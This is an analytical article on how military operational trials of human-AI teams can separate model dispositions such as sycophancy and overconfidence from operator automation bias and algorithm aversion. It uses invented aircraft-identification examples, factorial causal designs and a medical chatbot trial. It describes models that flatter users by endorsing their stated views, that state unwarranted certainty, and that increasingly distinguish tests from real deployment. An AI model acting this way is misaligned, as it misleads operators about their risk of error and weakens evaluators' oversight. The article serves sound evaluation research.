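# Separating model dispositions from operator behavior in trials of human-machine teams

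## What a team trial measures and why its score does not show the cause

Operational evaluation tests whether a system works when its intended users carry out realistic missions with it. Armed forces do this late in the development of a weapon, sensor or piece of software, usually before they commit to buying or fielding it in quantity. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules. It requires testers to use "typical military users" and realistic combat conditions, and it allows the contractor's employees to take part only in jobs they will also do once the system is in service. One main aim is to establish operational effectiveness, meaning how well "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. If the system contains an AI model, the score measures how well the people and the model perform together.

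To test a model alone, without an operator, the tester gives it a benchmark, a prepared set of questions with a scoring rule, and counts the good answers. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, likens benchmarks to developmental testing, the engineering tests that precede operational ones. She warns that results on reasoning benchmarks often fail to predict how well a system built on a large language model (a program that generates text after training on vast amounts of it) will do on tasks that require human reasoning. The question she poses for military evaluators is how well such a system supports its users on those tasks as part of a human-machine team.

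*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, invited proposals in March 2026 for a system to test humans alone, AI alone and the two as a team. A team score by itself is still the right measure for deciding whether to field a human-machine team, since the mission succeeds or fails as a whole, but it is a poor guide to what went wrong.

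### The causes that one score mixes

Suppose a staff officer has to assess an unidentified aircraft approaching a defended area, and can question a language model that has access to the aircraft's track, flight schedules and intelligence reports. Errors in this kind of judgment can kill civilians, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The officer may misjudge the aircraft for several different reasons.

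Some causes of a team's score lie in the model's dispositions. A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, as distinct from what it can do. For example, a model may be able to recognize an airliner from its track but still tend to call it hostile when an officer's question suggests that it is. A few good answers are decent evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of disposition. Test conditions can also change the model's behavior. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

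Sycophancy is a model's shift toward the user's stated or implied view beyond what that view is worth as evidence. For example, the officer writes that an aircraft looks hostile, and the model reports a probable attacker when it would otherwise have identified the same track as an airliner. An experienced officer's opinion is some evidence, so a good adviser would move a little on hearing it. Model overconfidence is expressed certainty that exceeds the rate at which the model is right, as when it describes its identifications as almost certain and three in ten turn out wrong. O'Brien traces both problems to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which developers adjust a model toward the answers that people rate highly. This training rewards agreement with people and contributes to wrong answers in a confident tone.

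Other reasons lie with the officer. Automation bias is an operator's tendency to follow machine advice, or wait for it, when available evidence warrants otherwise. For example, the officer accepts the model's "hostile" label although a transponder code on the next screen matches a scheduled flight. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject machine advice that the evidence favors. An officer who saw the model misidentify a cargo plane yesterday might dismiss a well-supported warning today. Both are failures of reliance, the extent to which the operator's decision follows the model's advice, whether or not it should. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary, raises both worries about the generative models now in military use. Fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may invite too much deference, and operators bypass systems they have learned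 not to trust.

A feedback loop needs both parties, because the operator's view changes the model's answers and those answers change the operator's view. For example, an officer using the model mentions a faint suspicion, and the model gives it some support. The officer then writes back with the suspicion as a working assumption, and the model's next answer treats it as established.

### One decision, step by step

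The causes enter at different points, and it helps to follow a single decision from start to finish.

1. First view. The officer looks at the track and forms an opinion, perhaps "probably hostile", because the aircraft is off the usual air route and does not answer the radio. Automation bias can already enter here, if the officer forms no view and waits for the model.
2. Message to the model. "What is this aircraft?" leaves the officer's view out. "Confirm that this is an attacker" puts it in. The second wording is a natural way to ask, and it gives a sycophantic model something to agree with.
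3. Answer. Sycophancy can change which identification the model gives, and overconfidence can change how sure the answer sounds. An ordinary lack of ability shows up here as well.
4. Acceptance or check. The officer takes the answer as it stands or compares it with the track, the schedule and the radio log. Automation bias leads the officer to skip a check that the evidence called for, and algorithm aversion leads the officer to throw away a good answer.
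5. Decision. The officer reports an assessment to the commander.

If the officer writes to the model again after step 4, the new message reflects a view that the first answer has already influenced. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat, which can create a feedback loop.

The mission score depends on step 5, but the events that distinguish the causes happen earlier, and some of them leave no record by default. Software can easily store the messages and the answers. However, the officer may never voice an initial judgment, and a glance at another screen may leave no trace, so an evaluator who wants a record of either has to arrange for it before the trial starts.

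### How five causes produce the same poor score

In an imaginary trial, a team assesses 100 aircraft, each either hostile or harmless. The evaluator counts correct final assessments, and the team gets 70 right. The table shows five ways the team could have reached that score, using invented figures.

| Cause | Officers' first views right | Model's answers right | What happened in between | Final assessments right |
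|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 70 (90 if the messages had stated no view) | Officers state their view and the model endorses it every time | 70 |
| Model overconfidence | 80 | 70 | The model presents every answer as almost certain and officers give way | 70 |
| Automation bias | 80 | 70 | The model marks its 30 wrong answers as doubtful and officers accept them unchecked | 70 |
| Algorithm aversion | 70 | 90 | Officers keep their own view whenever the model differs | 70 |
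| Feedback loop | 80 | 80 in the first exchange, 70 in the last | On 10 aircraft a passing doubt grows into a wrong assessment over several messages | 70 |

The second and third rows have the same three counts, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by counting, even after recording every first view and checking every answer. They differ in whether the model warned officers that its advice might be wrong. Officers who are right 80 times in 100 behave sensibly when they yield to advice stated with near certainty, and the fault lies in the stated certainty. They do not have that excuse when they ignore an explicit note of doubt and contrary evidence is one screen away.

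A real trial would probably mix these cases, but it could also contain none of them. If the sensor data on 30 of the aircraft were too poor for anyone to use, an honest model and careful officers could also score 70.

The remedy depends on the cause, and some remedies do harm when the diagnosis is wrong. If the service responded to the score of 70 with a training course on language model errors, the course might help in the automation bias row. In the algorithm aversion row, the officers already discard too many good answers, and the course would encourage them to continue. Telling officers to trust the model more would do nothing in the sycophancy row, where the model already agrees with them, but asking it questions without stating a view could bring its answers up to 90.

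MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that new procurement guidance directs acquisition officials to write into contracts the principle that language models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the terms. In the overconfidence row, the department would have grounds to complain that the model failed to acknowledge uncertainty. It would have a much weaker case in the automation bias row, because the model flagged its doubtful answers and the officers ignored the flags.

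### Two good scores that mislead

A team with a good score can have the same problems as a team with a poor one, but people usually look for a cause only when the score is poor.

The team could get 90 of 100 aircraft right with a bad model and alert officers. If the model is right about only 60 aircraft, the team can still reach 90 if the officers check each answer against the track data and correct 30 of the 40 errors without changing any right answers. The system passes, but the officers might have reached 90 without the model, and perhaps faster. The score also depends on the officers having time to check. If a raid puts 20 aircraft on the screen at once and the officers catch only 10 of the 40 errors, the team's score falls to 70 with the same model.

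In another version, the model flatters the officers by agreeing with them, and the officers are usually right. Most of the aircraft in the scenarios are airliners on published routes, so the officers' first views are correct 90 times out of 100. The model agrees with every view they state, and the team scores 90. If the aircraft were less familiar and the officers' first views were correct only 60 times, the model would agree just as readily and the team would score 60.

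The flattering model is harder to detect than the bad one. Counting right answers is enough to identify the bad model, which scores 60 while the team scores 90. The flattering model scores 90 on the same count, which looks excellent, but every correct answer came from the officer who asked.

The flattering model's agreement can also mislead officers about their risk of error. Suppose a different model ignores the officer's view and, like the officer, is right 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the officer's. With two possible identifications, officer and model are both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. When they agree, they are therefore right in 81 of every 82 cases, or about 99 percent. The flattering model agrees whether the officer is right or wrong, so its agreement leaves the officer's chance of being right at 90 percent.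 An officer who mistakes its agreement for independent confirmation will believe that the risk of error is about 1 in 80 when it is 1 in 10. That is a serious mistake in an assessment that may lead to a missile launch, and a score of 90 would not reveal it.

Officers who are mostly right give the model few occasions to contradict them, which is part of the problem. O'Brien recommends that testers include a statistically useful number of prompts in which the user asserts something false or the correct answer is "no". The trial above had only ten such occasions, and they arose by accident.

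### What DoD Manual 5000.101 requires

The US rules written specifically for AI partly address these problems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, requires evaluation of a model as part of a larger system to cover its interaction with the system's other components, with the human-machine team and with the system as a whole. It lists tests of the model as a standalone component separately, among the things that evaluation of the model *may* include. Testers must also evaluate several aspects of human-machine integration, including how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, whether there is confidence between user and system, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time to prevent unintended mission outcomes.

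The point about unexpected behavior fits step 4 of the aircraft case well, since an officer there can notice that an identification makes no sense and act on it. It fits sycophancy badly, because an answer that repeats the officer's own opinion does not look unexpected and may give the officer nothing to recognize. The point about confidence has a similar gap, since officers with strong automation bias would meet it easily. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for developmental testers, comes closer with the phrase "calibrated trust", which usually means trust that matches how reliable the system is.

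The manual also has no procedure for dividing a result between model and operators. The overall test plan must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming, but the program decides how to design it. This may reflect the state of the field. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists models and measures of human-autonomy teaming among the open challenges and describes them as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

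The Department of Defense manual's larger limitation is its scope. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as an image classifier does. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language model in the aircraft case. The manual is not entirely consistent about this exclusion, because it requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

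The exclusion was still in place in mid-2026. As of July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), showed the manual with its original 2024 date and no changes. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no change to the general instruction after its release in December 2024. That instruction cites the manual as 5000.97, but the official list has it under 5000.101.

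Military use of language models has moved ahead of the procedures for testing them. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. It also reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of their release. The general instruction does not exclude generative AI, so its requirement for trained operators and realistic conditions still applies when the department acquires such systems. Evaluators can apply the manual's points on human-machine integration to a language model, but they will have to design their own comparisons to separate a flattering or overconfident model from a credulous officer.

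## Defining each contribution before the trial

Suppose the officers and the model in the aircraft example misidentify 24 of every 100 aircraft, and the commander asks how many of those errors the model caused. The answer depends on what the model is compared with, and different comparisons can give different correct answers. If the officers would misidentify 20 aircraft without a model, the model added 4 errors. If the team would misidentify 15 with a less sycophantic version of the model, the standard version added 9.

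The right comparison depends on the decision. A commander who might switch the model off needs a comparison with no model, and a program office that might pay for retraining needs a comparison with the retrained version. A trial can supply a comparison only if it includes both conditions, so the evaluator has to choose before the trial starts. People often make this choice too late. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, found it surprising that writers on multi-factor experiments had paid less attention to the quantities they wanted to know than to the formulas for estimating them.

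### Team error for a given model and procedure

Let Y(m, h) be the team's error rate when the operators use model m and work under procedure h. Here m is a particular version of the model with its settings, and h is whatever the service can prescribe for the operators, such as their instructions, training and checks. The interface, the scenarios, the time limits and the scoring rule stay the same throughout. If m₀ is the standard model, m₁ its replacement, h₀ the ordinary procedure and h₁ a revised one, the three quantities of interest are:

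- the model's contribution under procedure h: Y(m₀, h) − Y(m₁, h)
- the operators' contribution with model m: Y(m, h₀) − Y(m, h₁)
- the interaction: [Y(m₀, h₀) − Y(m₁, h₀)] − [Y(m₀, h₁) − Y(m₁, h₁)]

The interaction is the amount by which the model's contribution changes when the procedure changes. Swapping the roles of model and procedure in the formula gives the same number.

The definition of each contribution still contains a variable that someone must specify. For example, a model's contribution under the ordinary procedure can differ greatly from its contribution under the revised one.

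The notation follows the potential-outcomes approach to causation, which Dasgupta and colleagues extended to experiments with several factors. A potential outcome is the result that a unit, here one crew assessing one aircraft, would produce under a given combination of model and procedure, whether or not that combination occurs. With two models and two procedures, each unit has four potential outcomes, but the evaluator observes only one because the crew cannot assess the same aircraft afresh under the other three combinations. The evaluator therefore cannot observe the effect of replacing the model in a particular case. If the evaluator assigns the combinations at random, however, the differences between group averages are unbiased estimates of the average effects.

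The same definitions work when each result is either right or wrong. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) applies them to yes-or-no results in a study of racial discrimination in access to justice. That study has three factors with two levels each, which makes eight combinations and seven effects to define. An evaluator who varied the model, the procedure and the interface, with two versions of each, would have the same number of combinations and effects.

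Writing Y(m, h) requires two assumptions, and a military trial could easily violate either. The first is that a crew's result depends only on its own combination of m and h. If crews talk to each other and those with the standard model learn that it flatters people, they may start to behave like crews whose instructions include a warning. The second is that each combination has only one version. This assumption fails if some crews carry out a "required check" while others only sign for it, or if a vendor updates the model labeled m₀ halfway through the trial.

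The definition must also specify whom it covers. An average over the 40 crews in a trial is a different quantity from an average over every crew that will ever use the system, and estimating the second from the trial also requires an argument about how those 40 crews came to be in it.

Finally, h should be something the service can assign, so the difference between veteran and novice crews should not be treated as the operators' contribution. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025), a review for medical researchers, distinguishes interaction from effect modification. An interaction occurs when two things a doctor can give, such as two drugs, have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Effect modification means that a drug works differently in people with a certain genotype, which the doctor cannot prescribe. Experience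 is closer to the genotype. If a trial showed that the model misleads novices more than veterans, it would not follow that a longer course would turn novices into veterans, who may differ from them in many other ways.

### One table, several answers

An evaluator might compare the standard model with a version retrained to be less sycophantic, and the ordinary procedure with one that requires an independent check. In this check, a second officer assesses the aircraft from the raw data without seeing the exchange with the model. The table shows invented error rates for the four combinations of model and procedure.

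| | Ordinary procedure | Required independent check | Removed by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| Less sycophantic model | 15% | 12% | 3 points |
| Removed by replacing the model | 9 points | 2 points | |

Replacing the model reduces the error rate by 9 percentage points if the crews follow the ordinary procedure and by 2 if they already carry out the check. Introducing the check reduces it by 10 points with the standard model and by 3 with the new one. Making both changes reduces it by 12 points, less than the 19 that someone would promise the commander after testing each change separately and adding the results.

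The effects of the two remedies may overlap. Of the 24 errors per 100 aircraft, perhaps 7 would be prevented by either remedy alone. In these cases the standard model endorsed an officer's mistaken suspicion, but the retrained model would have disagreed, as would a second officer looking at the flight schedule. If only the new model would prevent 2 further errors, only the check would prevent 3, and neither would prevent the remaining 12, the counts match the table. But the table also fits other explanations. For example, the new model might correct 11 errors under the ordinary procedure and introduce 2 that the old one would have avoided, for the same net gain of 9. Each case has four potential outcomes and only one is observed, so the table cannot show which explanation is right.

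*A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), written mainly for epidemiologists, shows how to divide the joint effect of two factors into the effect of each alone and a remainder due to their interaction. Here the natural baseline is the best combination, which has 12% error. Restoring only the standard, sycophantic model adds 2 points (14 − 12), and restoring only the ordinary, unchecked procedure adds 3 (15 − 12). Restoring both adds 12 (24 − 12), so the remaining 7 points (12 − 2 − 3) are due to their interaction.

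An evaluator could also start from the present 24% and count how many percentage points each remedy removes. The total reduction is then 9 + 10 − 7 = 12, with a negative interaction. Both calculations use the same four error rates, but one describes faults that make each other worse and the other describes remedies that partly duplicate each other. If a report gives "the interaction" without its starting point, readers can't tell which description applies, and someone who sees a positive 7 may wrongly conclude that the remedies work better together than apart.

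For a service deciding what to buy, the rows and columns of the table are more useful than the division. If the check is already in force, retraining the model removes 2 points. Crews may skip the check when they are busy, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* gives a formula for such mixtures. Adapted to this table, the formula gives the new model's benefit as 2 points plus 7 times the share of assessments that crews make without the check. If they skip it one time in five, retraining removes 2 + 7 × 0.2 = 3.4 points. The formula holds only if the skipping is unrelated to the model in use. If crews skipped the check more often with the new model because they had come to trust it, the gain would be smaller and might vanish.

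### What the differences do not show

A difference between two error rates reflects everything the evaluator changed, which may include more than the cause of interest. The 9-point difference measures the effect of sycophancy only if the two versions of the model differ in nothing else. Retraining could easily have also made the new version better at reading tracks or more cautious in its wording, and some of the 9 points would then come from those changes.

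The same goes for the operators' contribution, which is easier to misread because "contribution" sounds like blame. A second officer's check removes 10 points of error, but the officers' automation bias did not necessarily cause all 10. The second officer will also catch mistakes that the first made by sensibly trusting an overconfident model, and in those cases the change in procedure corrects errors caused by a fault in the model.

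The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. *A Tutorial on Interaction* uses figures on lung cancer, with a risk of 0.11% in people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. In percentage points, the interaction is positive because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3. In ratios, it is negative. Asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6 and smoking by nearly 9, so both together would multiply it by about 52 if there were no interaction, but the actual factor is 41.

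Something similar could happen with the aircraft. Suppose both changes together had reduced team error to 8.75% instead of 12%. The new model would then cut errors by three eighths with or without the check. An analyst working in ratios would report no interaction, while one working in percentage points would report an interaction of 24 − 14 − 15 + 8.75 = 3.75 points. If both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so readers learn very little from being told only that "model and procedure interact". Percentage points are usually better for a fielding decision because they convert directly into numbers of aircraft. The tutorial makes the same case for medicine, where the difference in risk shows how many more people a limited supply of a drug would cure in one group than in another. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no results, uses ratios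 of odds by default, so the evaluator should state the scale in the analysis plan.

### Splitting the interaction by the Shapley value

Someone will eventually want one number for the model and one for the operators, adding up to 12. These are usually calculated with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a group of cooperating players. Each change's Shapley value is its average effect across every order in which the changes could happen.

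Two changes can be made in two orders. If the new model comes first, it removes 9 points and the check then removes 3. If the check comes first, it removes 10 points and the new model then removes 2. The new model's average contribution is (9 + 2) / 2 = 5.5 points and the check's is (3 + 10) / 2 = 6.5, which add up to the total of 12.

These figures are more commonly called main effects. Dasgupta and colleagues define a factor's main effect as the difference between its two levels, averaged over the levels of the other factor, which also gives 5.5 and 6.5 for this table. Their convention halves the interaction from 7 to 3.5. Two analysts with identical data could therefore correctly report different interactions, so it is worth checking which convention each trial used before comparing them.

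The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists three axioms that determine the division. Efficiency requires that the contributors' shares add up to the total and that anyone who contributes nothing gets nothing. Symmetry makes the shares depend on what the players do, not on their names. Linearity makes each player's share in two combined games the sum of their shares in each. The evaluator can therefore treat the table's 12 points as three separate games. The standard model produces 2 points on its own, the ordinary procedure produces 3 on its own, and the other 7 appear only when both are present. Symmetry splits those 7 equally because neither party produces any of them alone. The model's share is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 points, and the procedure's is 3 + 3.5 = 6.5.

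The half-and-half split therefore comes from a rule of fairness, not from any fact about aircraft or officers. The rule is reasonable for partners dividing a profit, but it is a poor guide to action because no single decision in the table removes 5.5 or 6.5 points. The new model would remove 5.5 points if crews skipped the check exactly half the time, but someone would have to establish that they do. Real programs also tend to make changes in a particular order. If the service can introduce the check next week and the vendor needs a year to retrain the model, the check will remove 10 points and retraining will then remove 2.

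The shares also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the causes. Suppose the ordinary procedure has two separate faults, a hurried first officer and the absence of a second one, and the 7 points appear only when both faults and the sycophantic model are present. The Shapley value then splits those points equally among the three causes, and the model's share drops from 5.5 to about 4.3 even though the results are the same. A vendor would therefore have an interest in listing many separate operator faults.

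Using the Shapley value still requires naming a comparison. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit for an outcome among the actions in a sequence, computes each contribution by replacing actions with alternatives drawn from a baseline policy. Someone has to choose that policy, as with m₁ and h₁.

A related method examines what went wrong in one particular case, which is usually the question after an accident. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In one run the treatment failed. They estimated that it would have succeeded with 82% probability if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, instead of mechanical ventilation. They attributed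 about 46% of that effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. The method then uses a Shapley calculation to divide the agents' share between the clinician and the AI.

This is hard to support with evidence, though it looks like what a board of inquiry would want after the loss of an airliner. The 82% is based on comparing the override with the action the clinician actually took, and Triantafyllou and colleagues note that any other valid action could serve as the reference. Different causal models can also fit the records equally well and give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise, so the researchers have to add assumptions to compute an answer. They know how the patient responds in a simulator, but a board of inquiry would have to defend a model of how the officer, the AI and the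 pilot would each have behaved. Estimating averages from a randomized trial takes far fewer assumptions, though the averages cannot explain a single case.

### Interactions and feedback loops

The 7 points are an interaction, which is a pattern in a table of results. The table cannot show that the officers and the model were misleading each other, because that would be a feedback loop, which is a process over time.

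*A Tutorial on Interaction* gives the example of a disease that develops in two independent stages. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage from 1% to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second from 1% to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. Neither exposure alters what the other does, but there is still an additive interaction of 0.04 percentage points because the disease requires both stages.

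A wrong identification can also need two stages, in which the model gives a wrong answer and the officers fail to catch it. Suppose each officer sends a single message and gets a single answer, so that no loop is possible. The standard model is wrong 40% of the time and the new one 25%, while the officers miss 60% of wrong answers under the ordinary procedure and 35% with the check. Multiplying gives error rates of 24% without the check and 14% with it for the standard model, and 15% and 8.75% for the new one. The interaction is 3.75 points. The first three rates match the table above, but the fourth is 12% in the table. That difference does not require a loop either. It would arise if the second officer were good at catching the errors that come from flattery and bad at catching the ones the new model still makes.

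A loop can also operate without producing an interaction. If the four error rates are 24%, 14%, 15% and 5%, the new model removes 9 points under either procedure, the check removes 10 with either model, and the interaction is zero. Yet in all four arms, a faint suspicion could harden over several messages into an error on three aircraft in every hundred, because the new model still gives way to persistent users and the second officer shares the first one's suspicion. These errors add the same three points to every arm, so comparing error rates can't reveal them. To find them, the evaluator needs tests that examine the order of events within a session.

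### Whether a team can be divided at all

A more basic objection is that the officer and the model form one cognitive system, so trying to separate their contributions is a mistake. On this view, the judgment that an aircraft is hostile develops through their exchange, and neither has a distinct share of it, just as neither half of a conversation contains the agreement reached in it.

Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) take the team as the unit of analysis and argue that a tester cannot predict its performance from knowledge of its individual members. They make this argument in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, an Institute for Defense Analyses briefing for the Pentagon's operational test office. Their example is a rescue team in which a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot carries them out and a medic treats them. Much of the team's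 performance depends on how the three alert each other and agree on priorities, which a tester cannot observe in any one of them alone.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, provide some evidence from a simulated journey through a minefield. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI judges whether it is clear, and a ground vehicle follows the chosen route. The researchers varied who made each judgment and who could override whom. These changes altered the results significantly even though technical performance stayed constant. If each party brought a fixed amount of skill or error, one would expect mixed arrangements to score between the human-only and AI-only ones, but they did not fall neatly between them. The humans were simulated by programmed rules, including one that increased "paranoia" after a run of clear roads, so the study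 shows what can happen more than what real crews do.

The two variables in Y(m, h) may not even be independent, because officers adapt to their tools. After a month with a model that contradicts them, they might phrase their questions more neutrally, or come to trust it and stop looking at the track. "Ordinary procedure" would then mean different behavior with the new model than with the old one. Neither disposition can appear without input from the other party, since sycophancy is a response to a user's view and automation bias is a response to a machine's advice. In the worked example, 7 of the 12 points cannot be attributed to either party alone.

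These arguments count strongly against the claim that 5.5 points of error are "the model's fault", except as a bookkeeping convention. They do much less to undermine the differences in the table, because the service cannot change a team as a single unit. Retraining a model, training crews and changing an interface are separate decisions, often with separate budgets and schedules, and each can go ahead without the others. An official choosing between them needs to know what each would achieve, and there is an answer even if the team's thinking is indivisible.

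The Pentagon already organizes the work this way, treating personnel, training and human factors engineering as separate domains, according to the National Academies' expert committee report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The committee emphasizes that training can never substitute for proper design and testing of the AI. It also calls for user testing before each software update. An update changes the model but not the crews, so its effect on team error is the model's contribution under the current procedure. Even the studies that favor the team view rely on some separation. Wojton and colleagues recommend measuring the human and the machine individually as well as together, because weaknesses in either may cause the team to fail. Singh and Szajnfarber had to change the arrangement while holding the technology fixed to show that the arrangement mattered.

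The evaluator can deal with adaptation by defining h as the rule the service issues and treating what officers do under it as part of the outcome. If officers stop looking at the track because the new model seems trustworthy, the resulting errors count in Y(m₁, h₀), as they should, because they would also occur in the field. But this works only if crews have used the new model long enough to form habits. A trial that gives them one afternoon with it estimates the effect of an unfamiliar model, which could be better or worse than the lasting effect.

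Some changes cannot be made separately. If the retrained model runs only in a new interface, the service cannot buy one without the other, and the evaluator can treat the pair as a single m₁. The trial will then measure the effect of the pair, and the evaluator cannot calculate from its results how much of that effect came from the model.

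## Comparing the model alone, operators alone and the team

The simplest way to investigate what produced a team's score is to remove one party at a time. The evaluator gives the same scenarios to the model alone, to operators alone, and to operators working with the model. Comparing these three arms shows whether the team does better or worse than the model or the operators do alone. This rules out some causes of a poor score, but rarely all but one.

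### What each pair of arms shows

The difference between the team and the operators alone is what a service gains or loses by giving its crews the model. In the notation of the previous section, the operators-alone arm is Y(m, h) with m set to "no model".

Comparing the team with the model alone shows how the model's performance changes when a person asks the questions and makes the decision. This comparison is necessary for anyone who proposes removing the operator or suspects that the model's good answers aren't reaching the final decision. Comparing the model alone with the operators alone shows which does the task better unaided. This is the easiest comparison to run, because nobody has to learn a new tool, but it doesn't show how the two work together.

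The evaluator also has to decide what "alone" means. Operators alone could be officers with only a track on a screen, or officers with the databases, phone lines and colleagues they have today. If the trial is meant to inform a purchase, today's tools are the better baseline, because the model would replace or supplement them. To test the model alone, the evaluator has to choose its input. A complete written summary of the case would give the model details that an officer might never have typed.

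The first section described five imaginary teams that each got 70 of 100 aircraft right for a different reason. The table shows what they would score in all three arms, assuming that officers working alone are as accurate as they were in their first views and that the evaluator asks the model a neutral question.

| Cause | Operators alone | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 90 | 70 |
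| Algorithm aversion | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Model overconfidence | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Automation bias | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Feedback loop | 80 | 80 | 70 |

Sycophancy and algorithm aversion produce identical results. In both cases, the model alone does much better than the officers alone, but the team does no better than the officers. An evaluator can tell the two apart by checking the model's answers during the team's sessions, which are right 70 times with sycophancy and 90 times with aversion. The same check can't distinguish overconfidence from automation bias, because they differ only in the certainty the model states. The feedback loop is the only cause here that makes the team worse than either member, but a confusing screen or a tight deadline could have the same effect.

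In a real trial, an officer may also leave a detail out of the question, mistype a track number or misread a correct answer. Such mistakes could account for the whole 20-point gap between model and team in the first row. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the model is sycophantic or that the officers distrust machines, and the evaluator has to examine the exchanges between the officers and the model.

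### Where good answers get lost

A large medical trial shows how much researchers can learn from the three arms when they also keep the conversations. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider.

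The participants played the patient, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

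Most people in the control group used a search engine or went to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore shows that these models added nothing to ordinary internet research. They might still help someone with no other source, such as an officer whose data link has failed, but testing that would require an arm in which people had no tools.

The saved conversations make it possible to split the gap between model and team into two parts.

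| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points of the drop from the model alone to the team occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, which left the participant nothing to accept or reject. At least another 31 points were lost after the model had mentioned one. A three-arm trial without records of the conversations would have shown only the total drop.

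Algorithm aversion is a doubtful explanation for the later loss, although the loss resembles it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at recognizing the good ones. Most participants apparently neither discarded all the suggestions, as people with strong algorithm aversion would, nor copied them all, as people with strong automation bias would, but could not tell which to keep. Part of the loss also arises because a shorter list has fewer chances to include a relevant condition.

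Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what happened before the model answered. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the symptoms of gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

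The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two other participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The error is hard to assign to one side because the first participant left out an important clue and the model gave reassuring advice without asking how the headache began.

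The transcripts contain hints of sycophancy and overconfidence, two dispositions that concern a military evaluator. Several participants mainly asked closed questions that suggested an answer, such as "Could this be related to stress?" One explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". However, the researchers did not test whether the models' answers moved toward the participants' guesses, or whether the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. The trial therefore shows fairly well where the losses occurred, but not whether sycophancy or overconfidence caused them.

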